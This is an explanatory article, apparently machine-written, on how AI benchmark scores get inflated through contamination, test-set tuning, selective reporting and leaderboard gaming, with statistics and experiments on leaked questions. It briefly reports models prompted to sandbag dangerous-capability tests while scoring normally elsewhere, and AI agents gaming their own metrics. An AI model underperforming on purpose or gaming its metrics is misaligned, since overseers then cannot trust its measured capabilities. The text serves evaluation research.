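# AI benchmark practices that researchers tolerate and regulators may treat as misconduct

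## What AI benchmarks are and which practices are in question

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers and companies use to compare AI models. For example, the widely quoted MMLU has 14,042 multiple-choice questions at college level, and a model's score is the share it answers correctly. Companies publish such scores when they release a model. A score can overstate a model's ability if test questions leaked into the training data, or if the developer chose its settings after seeing the results or left poor results unpublished. Machine-learning researchers know this happens and seldom punish it, but a consumer regulator, an auditor or a court hearing a shareholder's claim may consider the same conduct deceptive.

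Benchmarking relies on dividing data into a training set and a test set. Developers build a model on the first and score it on the second, whose questions should not influence how the model is built. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) lists four components of the method: a stated problem, data split in this way, a metric that turns answers into a number, and a public leaderboard that ranks models by that number.

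According to statistical theory, developers should lock the test set away, but in practice they put it on the internet for anyone to use, as the computer scientist Moritz Hardt recounts in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. This did surprisingly little harm in image recognition in the 2010s. Models that ranked high on one dataset mostly ranked high on others, although their scores did not carry over. A claim that one model beat another was therefore sounder than a claim that a model was 90% accurate. Even rankings are less reliable for large language models, which train on text from much of the web. Outsiders cannot tell what a given model has seen, and a weak model that has trained on similar questions can outrank a better one that has not.

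### From training to a published score

Northfield, a fictional company, wants scores on two benchmarks for the launch of its language model, Larch. GPQA-Diamond consists of 198 multiple-choice science questions, and SWE-bench Verified requires the model to fix 500 bugs from open-source projects.

Northfield begins by gathering terabytes of web text, some of which contains benchmark questions. Someone has to decide how thoroughly to search for and remove these questions. The collection is too large for people to read, so software filters it, and a lax filter can raise Larch's score without anyone intending it.

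Training then produces a dozen variants of Larch, which differ in their settings or last stage of training, and Northfield will release only one. If its staff pick the variant that scores highest on the 198 GPQA questions, they will be selecting partly for luck on those questions.

Running a benchmark requires a harness, the software that puts the questions to the model and scores the answers. *Why benchmarking is hard*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, compares four common implementations of GPQA-Diamond and finds four different prompts. Their default temperature, which controls how much chance enters the model's choice of words, ranges from 0 to 1. With one open model, Epoch AI got average scores between 74% and 80% depending on prompt and temperature. Repeated runs under identical settings varied about as much, so the differences may be noise. Even so, a developer who tries six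 settings and reports only the best score benefits from that noise. Older models could be far more sensitive to such differences. *Questionable Practices in Machine Learning* (Leech, Vazquez and colleagues, 2024) cites Meta's Llama-65b, which scored about 30% lower on MMLU under one harness than under two others because of tiny differences in formatting.

SWE-bench Verified is more complicated to run because Larch needs a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools and runs it step by step through the task. Epoch AI reports that changing only the scaffold moved the score by up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and by up to 15% for the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking. Northfield also decides how many attempts Larch gets. Under a rule called pass@k, a task counts as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. A model with a 40% chance of success on each independent attempt has about a 92% chance (1 −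 0.6⁵) of succeeding at least once in five attempts. Both figures are true of the same model, so readers learn little from a score in a table unless they know which figure it is.

Some tasks may not run. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems for its o3 and o4-mini models because of infrastructure trouble. If Larch repaired 350 faults in such a run, Northfield could divide by 477 and report 73.4%, or divide by 500 and report 70%.

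The launch table comes last, with a column for Larch, columns for its rivals and a row for each benchmark. Northfield chooses the benchmarks, the rivals and the conditions. Leech and colleagues give the example of Gemini's launch, where Google compared a Gemini score based on a majority vote over 32 answers with a GPT-4 Turbo score that used no such vote. Companies display launch scores much more prominently than the conditions behind them. OpenAI's launch page from September 2026, *GPT-6 Astra*, opens with 98% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath Tier 4 and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. In *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, Marie (2026) looked at releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from a single week and complained that such results often appear with very little information about harness, prompts, tools or sampling.

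Many of these choices are legitimate. Elicitation, the effort spent on prompts, tools and computing to bring out what a model can do, takes knowledge that the developer has and an outsider may lack. The Chinese company MiniMax reports that its model scored 23 percentage points higher on one benchmark through the company's own interface than through the standard one, so an outside tester using the standard one would have badly understated what the model can do.

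There is also some direct evidence of honest reporting. Epoch AI ran GPQA on a selection of top models and found no significant difference from the developers' reported scores for any of them. This is evidence against crude inflation on that benchmark, but it cannot rule out subtler kinds. A rerun puts the same public questions to the same trained model, so any gain from leaked questions, or from picking the variant that happened to score best, would appear in both scores.

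### The four practices

*Contamination* covers any route by which test questions or answers reach a model before or during the test. 虎嗅网's *大模型的进步，为什么越来越难衡量了？* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology press, describes a case that OpenAI found. One SWE-bench Verified task could be passed only by adding a parameter with a particular name, which neither the task description nor the code revealed. GPT-5.2's reasoning referred from memory to a later version of the project that had such a parameter, and the model added it and passed. OpenAI then found traces of memorised material in its own and competitors' models, which could have got there without anyone cheating, and it stopped reporting the benchmark in February 2026.

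*Test-set tuning* means choosing settings, prompts or model versions by their score on the test set. Leech and colleagues give an extreme example involving the random seed, the arbitrary number that determines the random parts of training. Choosing the best of 10,000 seeds gave a gain of 1.82% on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, without any improvement in the method.

The long-established remedy is to tune on one part of the data and report results on another. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, suggests using 70–80% of the items for tuning and keeping the rest unseen until the end. The network, which joins nine countries and the European Union, calls failure to separate the two "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in elicitation. It uses the mild word "mistakes" in guidance for outside evaluators,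 who have no product to sell.

*Selective reporting* means publishing favourable results while withholding others. Northfield would be doing it if it ran ten benchmarks and published only the seven where Larch came first. Choosing which rival models to compare against can have a similar effect. Leech and colleagues point to the launch of Claude 3, where Anthropic compared its model with GPT-4 although the stronger GPT-4 Turbo was available.

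*Leaderboard gaming* means raising a model's public rank without a matching gain in ability. Some leaderboards rank models by the votes of people who compare two answers, and voters respond to style as well as substance. A developer can raise its rank by entering a variant that is chattier than the model it releases, as critics accused Meta of doing with Llama 4 in 2025.

### A catalogue of 44 practices

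Leech and colleagues have compiled the broadest inventory of such conduct. They borrow the term "questionable research practice" from psychology, where it means conduct that can distort a result without fabricating it. Their inventory has three main categories. Contamination means much the same as above. Cherrypicking is choosing, from many runs and configurations, those that make one's own model look better or a rival's look worse. Misreporting covers errors and misleading presentation, from omitting error bars to making grand claims about "reasoning" based on a narrow test.

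The last two groups on the list are "amplifiers", which make the other practices worse, and practices that stop outsiders from reproducing or auditing a result, such as hiding the sources of the training data. A column headed "Accidental?" marks each entry on the list "Plausibly" or "No".

| Group | Practices | Plausibly accidental | Not accidental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination | 10 | 8 | 2 |
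| Cherrypicking | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Misreporting | 12 | 5 | 7 |
| Amplifiers | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Obstacles to reproduction | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| Total | 44 | 26 | 18 |

Contamination is the easiest kind of practice to commit innocently, except for rewording test questions in order to train on them and obtaining the answers to a private test. Misreporting is the hardest to commit innocently, because someone has to write the table of results.

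The column is only a rough guide. It lists choosing the best prompt after seeing the results as plausibly accidental, but not choosing the best sampling settings that way, with no obvious reason for the difference. A "No" also doesn't imply dishonesty. Reporting a single run without error bars gets a "No", but a team may do it openly because a second run costs too much.

Leech and colleagues list things that could make a score partly spurious, and they give examples to prove that each can happen. They expressly decline to claim that most reported performance is spurious or to say how common any of the practices is, so the length of the list doesn't measure how serious the problem is.

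They suggest two reasons why it happens. One is that researchers certify their own results. The people who design a method also evaluate it against its competitors, and because negative findings are hard to publish, they have a strong incentive to err in their own method's favour. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with school and bar examinations, which have proctors, identity checks and appeals. Independent AI testers exist, but according to *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, their figures are not the ones people cite most often. In July 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026) announced a voluntary programme that tests models on data their developers have not seen.

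The other cause is that AI research has become an industry while keeping the outward forms of a science. A scientist will say that training on the test set doesn't serve their ends, but a company that wants the best product, or the most attention, may reasonably say that it does. Leech and colleagues object only when a company uses such means and then makes a scientific claim, and they want companies to declare any departure from academic norms.

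Both explanations are based on incentives, and Leech and colleagues do not test either against data. Self-certification would bias even a university group with nothing to sell. Industrialisation better explains secrecy about training data, which companies withhold because they fear competitors and copyright suits.

### Who relies on the scores

Loose conventions in benchmark tables did limited damage while the readers were other researchers, who knew the conventions. But benchmark results have long influenced funders too. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), poor results on a speech benchmark run by the US defence research agency DARPA in 1987 helped cause a long shortage of AI funding, and a success on ImageNet in 2012 helped end it.

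Benchmark results now have a much wider audience. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a review of about 100 critical studies, European Commission researchers Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) describe benchmarks as part of corporate marketing aimed at customers and investors. Hardt notes that technology executives cite their MMLU scores to shareholders, and that one unexpected result on reasoning benchmarks shook stock markets worldwide. NIST (2026) lists business decision-makers and procurement specialists among the users of evaluation reports.

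Governments use the scores too. Under the European Union's AI Act, benchmarks help to determine which general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk". This can tempt developers to seek low scores instead of high ones. Eriksson and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on tests of dangerous capabilities while maintaining their performance on other tests.

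A procurement officer who reads a score of "92%" has no reason to suspect that the model had five attempts at each task, and an investor who sees seven benchmark results will not think to ask about three that were left out. Wohnig and colleagues observe that teams may train on test sets or report selectively, "often within current norms". Those norms bind researchers at most. Buyers did not agree to them and usually do not know them, so a regulator who protects buyers has little reason to adopt them. There is also no settled professional standard yet. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments that closed in March 2026, describes consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge".

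### Error, questionable practice and fraud

In ordinary language, an error is a false result that its author believes. Such errors are common wherever people use machine learning. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023), a survey of the literature, identifies 17 fields in which data leakage, a flaw of the same kind as contamination, had affected 294 papers in all. Fraud is a statement that its author knows to be false and wants others to believe, such as a score for a test that nobody ran. Questionable practice falls between error and fraud: the harness did produce the reported score, but the developer chose or presented it in a way that makes the model look better than the full record would. Formal research-integrity rules instead define misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism.

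Training a model on test questions can be an error, a questionable practice or fraud, even when the published score is identical. Suppose Larch's training data contains GPQA questions. If Northfield filtered the data carefully and missed them, it made an error. If an engineer found them before the score was published and the company didn't disclose them, most people would call that questionable at the least. If staff reworded the questions to get them past the filter, and the company then claimed on the launch page that Larch had not been trained on the test, it committed fraud.

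Much therefore depends on what the developer knew and what it told its readers. Leech and colleagues are not persuaded that full reporting would solve nearly all of these problems by letting readers discount a score for the runs and settings behind it. Supplementary material can run to hundreds of pages that few readers could analyse, and while companies keep their training data secret, an outsider can rarely tell whether a score reflects memorisation or ability.

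## Statistical theory of choosing the best result

A developer that tests several variants of a model on the same questions and reports the highest score will tend to overstate what the model can do, even if every figure is accurate and no question has leaked. The highest score reflects luck as well as ability, and the luck will not carry over to new questions. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to be whoever most overestimated the prize's value.

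### A worked example

Suppose Northfield tests Larch on 500 questions, and Larch's true accuracy is 70%, meaning it would get 70% right in an unlimited supply of similar questions. Its score on any particular 500 will be a little higher or lower, depending on which questions the benchmark contains. The typical size of this deviation, the standard error, is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500), or about 2 percentage points.

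With a single variant, luck is as likely to lower the score as to raise it. Suppose Northfield tests 27 variants, the number Meta tested before it released Llama 4, and all of them have a true accuracy of 70%. The highest of 27 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.0 standard errors above the mean. Northfield should therefore expect its best variant to score about 74%, with the extra 4 points due entirely to luck.

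In practice the errors are not independent, because the variants answer the same questions and tend to get the same ones right. Error that all the variants share does not affect which one wins and averages out to zero, so only the error specific to each variant inflates the winner's expected score. If the errors of any two variants have a correlation of ρ, the expected excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.75 therefore halves the excess, from 4 points to 2.

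The table shows the expected excess in percentage points for other numbers of variants, again with 500 questions and a true accuracy of 70%.

| Variants tested | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 27 | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 5.1 | 2.6 |
| 1,000 | 6.6 | 3.3 |

The first few attempts inflate the best score the most. Going from one variant to ten adds about 3 points, while going from 100 to 1,000 adds only 1.5. The inflation is larger on shorter tests. With GPQA-Diamond's 198 questions, the standard error at the same accuracy is 3.3 points, so the best of a dozen equally good variants would score about 5 points too high if their errors were independent. Halving that excess takes four times as many questions.

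Choosing the best score inflates it most when the variants are equally good. If one variant really is 10 points better than the others, it will almost certainly win regardless of luck, and its score will be nearly unbiased. The winner can't have been luckier than the luckiest variant, so when the variants differ in ability, the figures in the table are upper limits on the bias.

Choosing the variant that scores highest is acceptable, since it is often the best one. But it is a mistake to report the score used to make that choice, because picking the highest score biases it upward. The usual remedy is to report the variant's score on separate questions, which removes this bias.

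### Estimates from real benchmarks

Choosing the best result also inflates the top score on a public leaderboard, even if each developer submits only one model, since readers look at the top of the list. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated the size of this effect on 14 benchmarks. For each benchmark, they drew 5,000 random samples of its tasks, reranked the models on each sample, and measured how far the winner's score on the sample exceeded its score on the full test. They then averaged these differences and scaled the result to the length of the full test.

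On SWE-bench Verified, which had 173 entries, the two tied leaders scored 79.2%, and Xu and colleagues estimate that this was 0.9 points too high. If all 173 entries had been equally good and their errors independent, the excess would have been nearly 5 points. It is smaller evidently because the entries differ in ability and their errors are correlated. Still, 0.9 points is a lot at the top of this leaderboard, where seven of the 13 rises in the best score during 2025 were smaller than that. The estimates for the other benchmarks range from 0.09 to 3.86 points, with the largest on a test of only 50 tasks.

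The method was tested by ranking the models on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescoring the leader on the other half. The correction reduced the leader's average error from 2.4 points to 0.7. It accounts only for the entries on the leaderboard, so if a developer privately tried 20 variants and submitted one, that choice adds bias that the correction does not remove.

In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used two automatic tuning methods to search for good prompts for 11 open models on the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They then scored the shortlisted prompts on separate questions and compared several ways of reporting the result. The top prompt's score on the questions used to pick it was on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value, depending on the subject and the tuning method.

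Those figures overstate the winner's curse. The reference is a nearly equally weighted average over all the shortlisted prompts, so part of the gap is the real advantage of a good prompt over an average one. Zhang and colleagues also tried a method that gives a fairer comparison, repeatedly picking the best prompt on half of the questions and scoring it on the other half. The naive estimates exceed that method's by only 0.7 to 0.9 points. In their simulations, the bias grew with the number of prompts searched, as the theory predicts.

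### Fixed choices and adaptive ones

If the variants are fixed before anyone sees a score, a standard inequality shows that with k variants and n questions, the chance that at least one score is wrong by more than ε is at most 2k·exp(−2ε²n). For a given probability, the margin of error ε is roughly proportional to √(log k / n), so it grows very slowly with k. With 500 questions and 27 variants, there is at least a 95% chance that every score is within 8.4 points of its true value. With 27,000 variants, the margin is 11.8 points, only about 40% wider.

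The inequality no longer holds if the developer looks at each score before deciding what to try next. Every score reveals a little about the hidden answers, which the developer can use in choosing the next variant. In the worst case, the error grows roughly as √(k/n).

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, demonstrate this with an attack that requires no knowledge of the subject. A competition asks yes-or-no questions, keeps the answers secret and publishes the score of every submission. The attacker proceeds as follows:

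1. Submit k sets of random answers.
2. Keep the sets that scored at least 50%.
3. For each question, submit the answer given by the majority of the sets kept.

Each set of random answers that the attacker keeps is right slightly more often than chance on the n public questions, by an amount on the order of 1/√n, because the attacker discarded the sets that scored poorly. A majority vote among the kept sets combines these small advantages into a large one. Blum and Hardt simulated a contest with 12,000 questions, of which 4,000 counted towards the public score. The attacker's public score kept improving with more submissions, but the final answers to the other 8,000 questions were no more accurate than random guessing.

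With 1,000 submissions and 4,000 hidden answers, the attacker's public score would be about 61% by a normal approximation, while the luckiest of the 1,000 random sets would score under 53%. Adaptive choices make much less difference when there are few attempts. With 27 submissions on 500 questions, the attacker would gain about 5 points, compared with 4.5 from reporting the luckiest set. Rounding the published scores slightly does not prevent the attack, which works if the scores are accurate to within about 1/√n, or 1.6 points for 4,000 questions.

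The worst-case bias from reusing a test set is largest for yes-or-no questions. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) prove in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* that this bias is smaller when each question has many possible answers.

Ordinary tuning leaks information through scores as this attack does, although no honest developer works like the attacker. An engineer changes a prompt, sees the score rise, keeps the change and tries another. Automation makes this cycle easy to repeat. *AIRA_2* (2026), a paper on AI agents that do machine-learning research, reports earlier experiments on MLE-bench, a set of data-science competitions. Agents won medals 9 to 13 percentage points more often when the experimenters picked each agent's final entry by its test score instead of by the validation score that had guided the agent's search. The paper attributes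 the gap to agents gaming their own metrics and to reuse of the validation data. Some of the gap must also come from the winner's curse, because the experimenters used the same test data to pick the entries and award the medals.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt also propose a defence called the Ladder. The competition organiser sets a margin and publishes a new score only if it beats the competitor's previous best by more than that margin. Otherwise the competitor sees that previous best again.

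Suppose the margin is 1 point and Northfield's best published score is 70%. A variant that gets 70.8% leaves the published score at 70%, while one that gets 71.4% raises it to 71%, because the organiser also rounds to the margin. Competitors therefore never see small lucky gains and cannot accumulate them as the attacker did. With a margin of 1 point, the published score can also rise at most about 100 times, which limits how much anyone can learn about the hidden answers, however many entries they submit.

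With a suitable margin, the error of the leader's published score is at most on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), even against a competitor who adapts to every result, so the bound grows only logarithmically with the number of submissions. No method can do better than about √(log k / n), even when all the models are fixed in advance. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) narrowed the gap with a randomised version whose error shrinks as 1/n^0.4 instead of 1/n^(1/3).

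In the simulated attack, the Ladder's published score stayed close to the true score. Blum and Hardt also applied it to 1,785 real submissions from a contest on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, and only a few places in the top ten changed. That contest had seen little overfitting, so the result suggests that the Ladder does no harm in an honest competition, but it doesn't show that the contest needed one.

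The Ladder may also help explain why reused test sets have remained more reliable than the worst case would suggest. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* found little evidence of substantial overfitting in over 100 Kaggle competitions. Developers who use the test set only to check whether a new model is clearly better than the last one are in effect applying the Ladder's rule, but they lose its protection if they act on every gain of a tenth of a point.

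An organiser can impose the Ladder only while it keeps the test answers private. The answers to a public benchmark such as MMLU are available to anyone, so the only safeguard is the developer's restraint.

### The cost of rigging a benchmark suite

Many leaderboards combine dozens of datasets into one ranking, which might seem to make them harder to manipulate. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many of the datasets a developer would have to train on to reach first place. Such training is deliberate contamination, which goes well beyond choosing a model variant that scored well by chance.

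A leaderboard can be modeled as an election in which the datasets are voters and the models are candidates. Each dataset ranks the models by their scores, and an aggregation rule combines these rankings or scores into one list. A developer who trains on a dataset "bribes" that voter to put the developer's model first, leaving the order of the other models unchanged. Economists and computer scientists who study voting call this problem shift bribery.

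The datasets that would raise a model's score most if the developer trained on them depend on how the benchmark combines scores. Under the arithmetic mean, they are the ones where the model has most to gain. Suppose a model trails the leader by 5 points on the average of 57 subjects. It has to gain 57 × 5 = 285 points in total to catch up. If it scores 40% on its five weakest subjects and training lifts those scores to 100%, it gains 5 × 60 = 300 points, which is enough.

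Mean win rate, a different rule, averages across datasets the share of models that a model equals or beats. The benefit of a large gain on one dataset therefore depends on how many rivals the model overtakes. Gordienko and colleagues prove that, if there are no ties, finding the cheapest set of datasets to train on is NP-hard under this rule, so no known method finds it quickly in every case.

The difficulty of finding the smallest set of datasets offers little practical protection. A fast approximate method never needs more than one and a half times the minimum number of datasets plus one, and standard software found the exact minimum for every model in the study. A developer also doesn't need to find the smallest set if it can train on all the datasets.

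Their figures for real leaderboards are more useful. For each model, they calculated the minimum number of datasets it would need to rank first. The table gives the median across models for MMLU (22 models) and for BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks (4,507 models).

| Aggregation rule | MMLU (57 subjects) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
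| Median score | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

Under pairwise majority, a model must match or beat each rival on at least half of the datasets. On both suites, mean win rate is the hardest rule to rig, and the typical model would have to train on most of the suite to do it.

However, a model already near the top has a stronger motive than the typical model and needs far less help. On MMLU, three of the 22 models could take first place by training on five subjects or fewer if models are ranked by arithmetic mean, but only one could if they are ranked by mean win rate. With mean win rate, though, adding or removing other models can change the order at the top. HELM, the Stanford project that supplied the MMLU results, chose mean scores for a 2025 leaderboard partly for this reason.

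A developer who cheats might need more datasets than the table shows, because the calculation assumes that training on a dataset brings a perfect score and does no harm elsewhere. Leaked questions may help only partly and can make a model worse at other tasks.

### What readers could do with the number of attempts

These calculations all assume a number of attempts or a set of leaked datasets. They give the direction of the error and its possible size, but only evidence about real developers can establish how often they make 27 attempts or train on a test. The formulas also don't include intent, so a team that tests 27 variants out of diligence should expect the same excess as one that does so to inflate its score. Because the direction of the error is predictable, a developer that has recorded its attempts can estimate the excess before publishing.

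Readers could correct a reported score for selection themselves if they had a record of what was tried. Suppose Northfield reports 74% on 500 questions. A reader who knows nothing else will take 74% as the best estimate of the model's accuracy. If Northfield adds that this was the best of 27 variants fixed in advance, the reader can work out that luck may account for about 4 points, and that the model's true accuracy probably lies between 70% and 74%, give or take the ordinary standard error. If the reader also knew that the variants' errors had a correlation of about 0.75, the estimate of the likely excess would fall to 2 points or less. Publishing each variant's result on each question would let readers calculate that correlation and apply Xu and colleagues' correction.

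A developer can easily understate the number of attempts. If Northfield ran 12 variants under six settings each, it made 72 attempts, but it could truthfully report testing 12 variants. Readers also need to know whether the developer used earlier scores to choose what to try next, because the formula for fixed variants can understate the error in that case. After a long series of such adaptive attempts, no simple subtraction will recover the true accuracy, so the developer has to test the chosen model on questions that played no part in the choice.

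## Experiments with leaked and rewritten test questions

Picking the highest-scoring of 27 variants adds a few points to a score, but leaked test questions can add far more. Researchers have measured the effect of leaks by deliberately training a model on test questions to see how much its score rises, and by writing new questions of the same kind to see how much existing models' scores fall.

### Adding test questions to the training data

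Leech and colleagues report that in 2023 Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra scored 74.4% on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, and 89.0% after a single exposure to the test. The same year, Yang and colleagues trained a fairly small model on reworded test questions, and its scores rose to GPT-4's level, according to *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026).

In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) investigated how many copies of a question it takes to inflate a score, which neither earlier result shows. They trained language models from scratch and inserted questions from seven benchmarks at random places in the training text. Some questions appeared four times, others appeared up to 144 times, and 10,000 never appeared. The table gives the percentage of questions that each model answered correctly. Model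 size is the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts.

| Model size | Never seen | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 96.5 |
| 350 million | 44.7 | 55.7 | 69.9 | 95.5 |
| 774 million | 49.2 | 64.8 | 81.3 | 96.1 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 95.4 |

Four copies of a question raised the accuracy of the two larger models by more than 15 points. But these models trained on only about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter, and commercial developers often use at least ten times as much text. The effect fades with that much text. When Bordt and colleagues trained the smallest model on 15 times as much, 12 copies of a question made no measurable difference. They also inserted four copies of benchmark questions partway through the training of OLMo-7B, an open model. Its accuracy rose by 17 points, but 87% of that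 gain disappeared after 13% of the remaining training, leaving about 2 points.

*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment and found the same fading, except that a significant effect remained for questions inserted 144 times. Its authors suspect those questions happened to be easier.

When test questions leak into training late, their effect has less time to fade. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which means they trained the finished model further on selected examples. With 15,000 clean examples, it averaged 42.5% on six benchmarks. With 10,000 clean examples and three copies of the benchmarks, it averaged 53.3%. The gain varied widely by benchmark. The score on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition rose from 21.7% to 40%, while the score on another competition did not change. A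 third version, trained on 1.2 million clean examples, scored higher than the contaminated one, averaging 61.2%, but used nearly 90 times as much data.

Models memorise the answers to multiple-choice questions more easily than written solutions, because they only have to recall which option is right. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 344 million parameters on text containing 0 to 3,162 copies of the MATH test, a set of 5,000 competition problems. Up to ten copies had almost no effect on scores, but around 100 raised them close to the maximum. In Bordt and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, a model of about the same size gained 11 points from four copies.

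Schaeffer and colleagues then reworded the problems or changed the numbers in them, and the scores fell back to almost zero. The models had memorised the solutions without learning any mathematics. But models this small could not have solved the problems anyway, so the experiment doesn't show how a capable model would do on a reworded version of a question it had memorised. The team also found that a bug made a popular evaluation harness mark about 30% of the benchmark's own reference solutions wrong, so some honest scores on MATH may have been too low.

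### Writing a fresh test

GSM8K is a public benchmark of school mathematics problems from 2021. In 2024 the data company Scale AI paid people to write 1,205 similar problems without help from a language model, and kept the new problems private. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) compares models' scores on GSM8K with their scores on the new test, called GSM1k.

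The models with the largest drops scored 8 points lower on the new problems than on GSM8K. Almost every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems, while the GPT, Claude and Gemini models of the time showed little or no drop. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to have larger drops, which suggests that they had memorised some of it, but this probability accounted for only about a third of the variation in the drops. Even models with large drops could do some mathematics. Phi-2 lost 6 points and still solved more than half of the new problems.

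Zhang, Da and colleagues think the best models more likely showed no drop because a strong model can solve such problems whether or not it has seen them than because their companies filtered the data more carefully. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. If they are right, a model can have trained on the whole test and show no drop.

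A lower score on new questions is evidence of leakage only if they are no harder than the old ones. For GSM1k, people given 15 minutes solved an average of 4.4 new problems and 4.1 old ones, so the new problems appear to be slightly easier, if they differ at all. Without such a check, the cause of a drop is unclear. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) found that leading models solved all 80 programming problems in Python but at most 11% of them in obscure languages such as Brainfuck. The models had seen little of those languages, but the languages are also awkward by design, so either factor could explain the gap.

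Recent coding models lose more points on altered tasks than the 2024 models lost on GSM1k. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) reruns a comparison in which testers changed the requirements or starting code of 89 benchmark tasks. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro's fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Some of the changes may have made the tasks harder, so these figures are weaker evidence than GSM1k's.

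### Whether rankings survive

Zhang, Da and colleagues took the idea for GSM1k from work on image recognition. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two benchmarks that researchers had reused for about a decade. They followed the original collection procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet test and 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 test. But the models that did better on the old tests also did better on the new ones, and by wider margins. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder and that reuse of the old tests had done little damage.

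The Kaggle study mentioned earlier had a similar result. Kaggle decides each contest on separate data that it uses only once. The final scores mostly agreed with the public ones, even though competitors had repeatedly submitted entries scored on the public data.

Together, these results are the best defence of the field's relaxed habits. Scores may be too high, but researchers mostly care about which model is better. This defence does not apply to a company that advertises the score itself.

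It also depends on conditions that language models do not meet. Kaggle competitors could not train on the hidden answers, and most ImageNet researchers trained on the same images. Developers of language models each gather their own text from the web, so one developer may train on a test that another has filtered out.

Some evidence nevertheless suggests that rankings of language models change little when test questions are reworded. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, ranked 47 public models on four benchmarks and again on reworded versions of the same questions. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places.

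They checked that the method could detect cheating by applying it to models that other researchers had deliberately trained on the tests. One such model fell 17 places on GSM8K when they switched to the reworded questions. In a simulation, they gave half of the models an unfair advantage on half of the questions, and the ranking changed noticeably only when the advantage reached about 16 points. Among the public models, 95% of the measured advantages were under 3.5 points.

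However, the 47 models date from 2023 and 2024 and range from very weak to strong, so most of the ranking would stay the same even with substantial cheating. When companies launch a model, they usually claim a narrow lead over one or two close rivals, and a shift of three places matters for such a claim.

The November paper describes a more recent case in which the order may well have changed. The researchers tested four base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions. They gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models wrote out other questions from the same test, with the correct answers. The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced the whole question and its reference answer. They then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks with every leaked question marked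 wrong.

| Base model | HumanEval leaked | GSM8K leaked | Average score | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash (Baidu) | 96.3% | 80.1% | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 (Xiaomi) | 73.8% | 4.4% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview (Tencent) | 6.7% | 5.1% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 0.8% | 78.0 | 76.5 |

The correction drops ERNIE from first place to last, but it is harsh because a model could have solved some of the leaked questions without having seen them. If each model could have earned two thirds of its lost points without the leak, ERNIE would still be narrowly ahead, but it would be last if the share were one half. The experiment shows that the leak was large and put ERNIE's lead in doubt.

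The finding that models forget what they have seen does not always hold. ERNIE could still recite most of HumanEval at the end of its training. *The Contamination Paradox* suggests that this is because how much of a test a model memorises depends on the model's size and on how much memorising the test helps it predict its training text.

### Training on the test task

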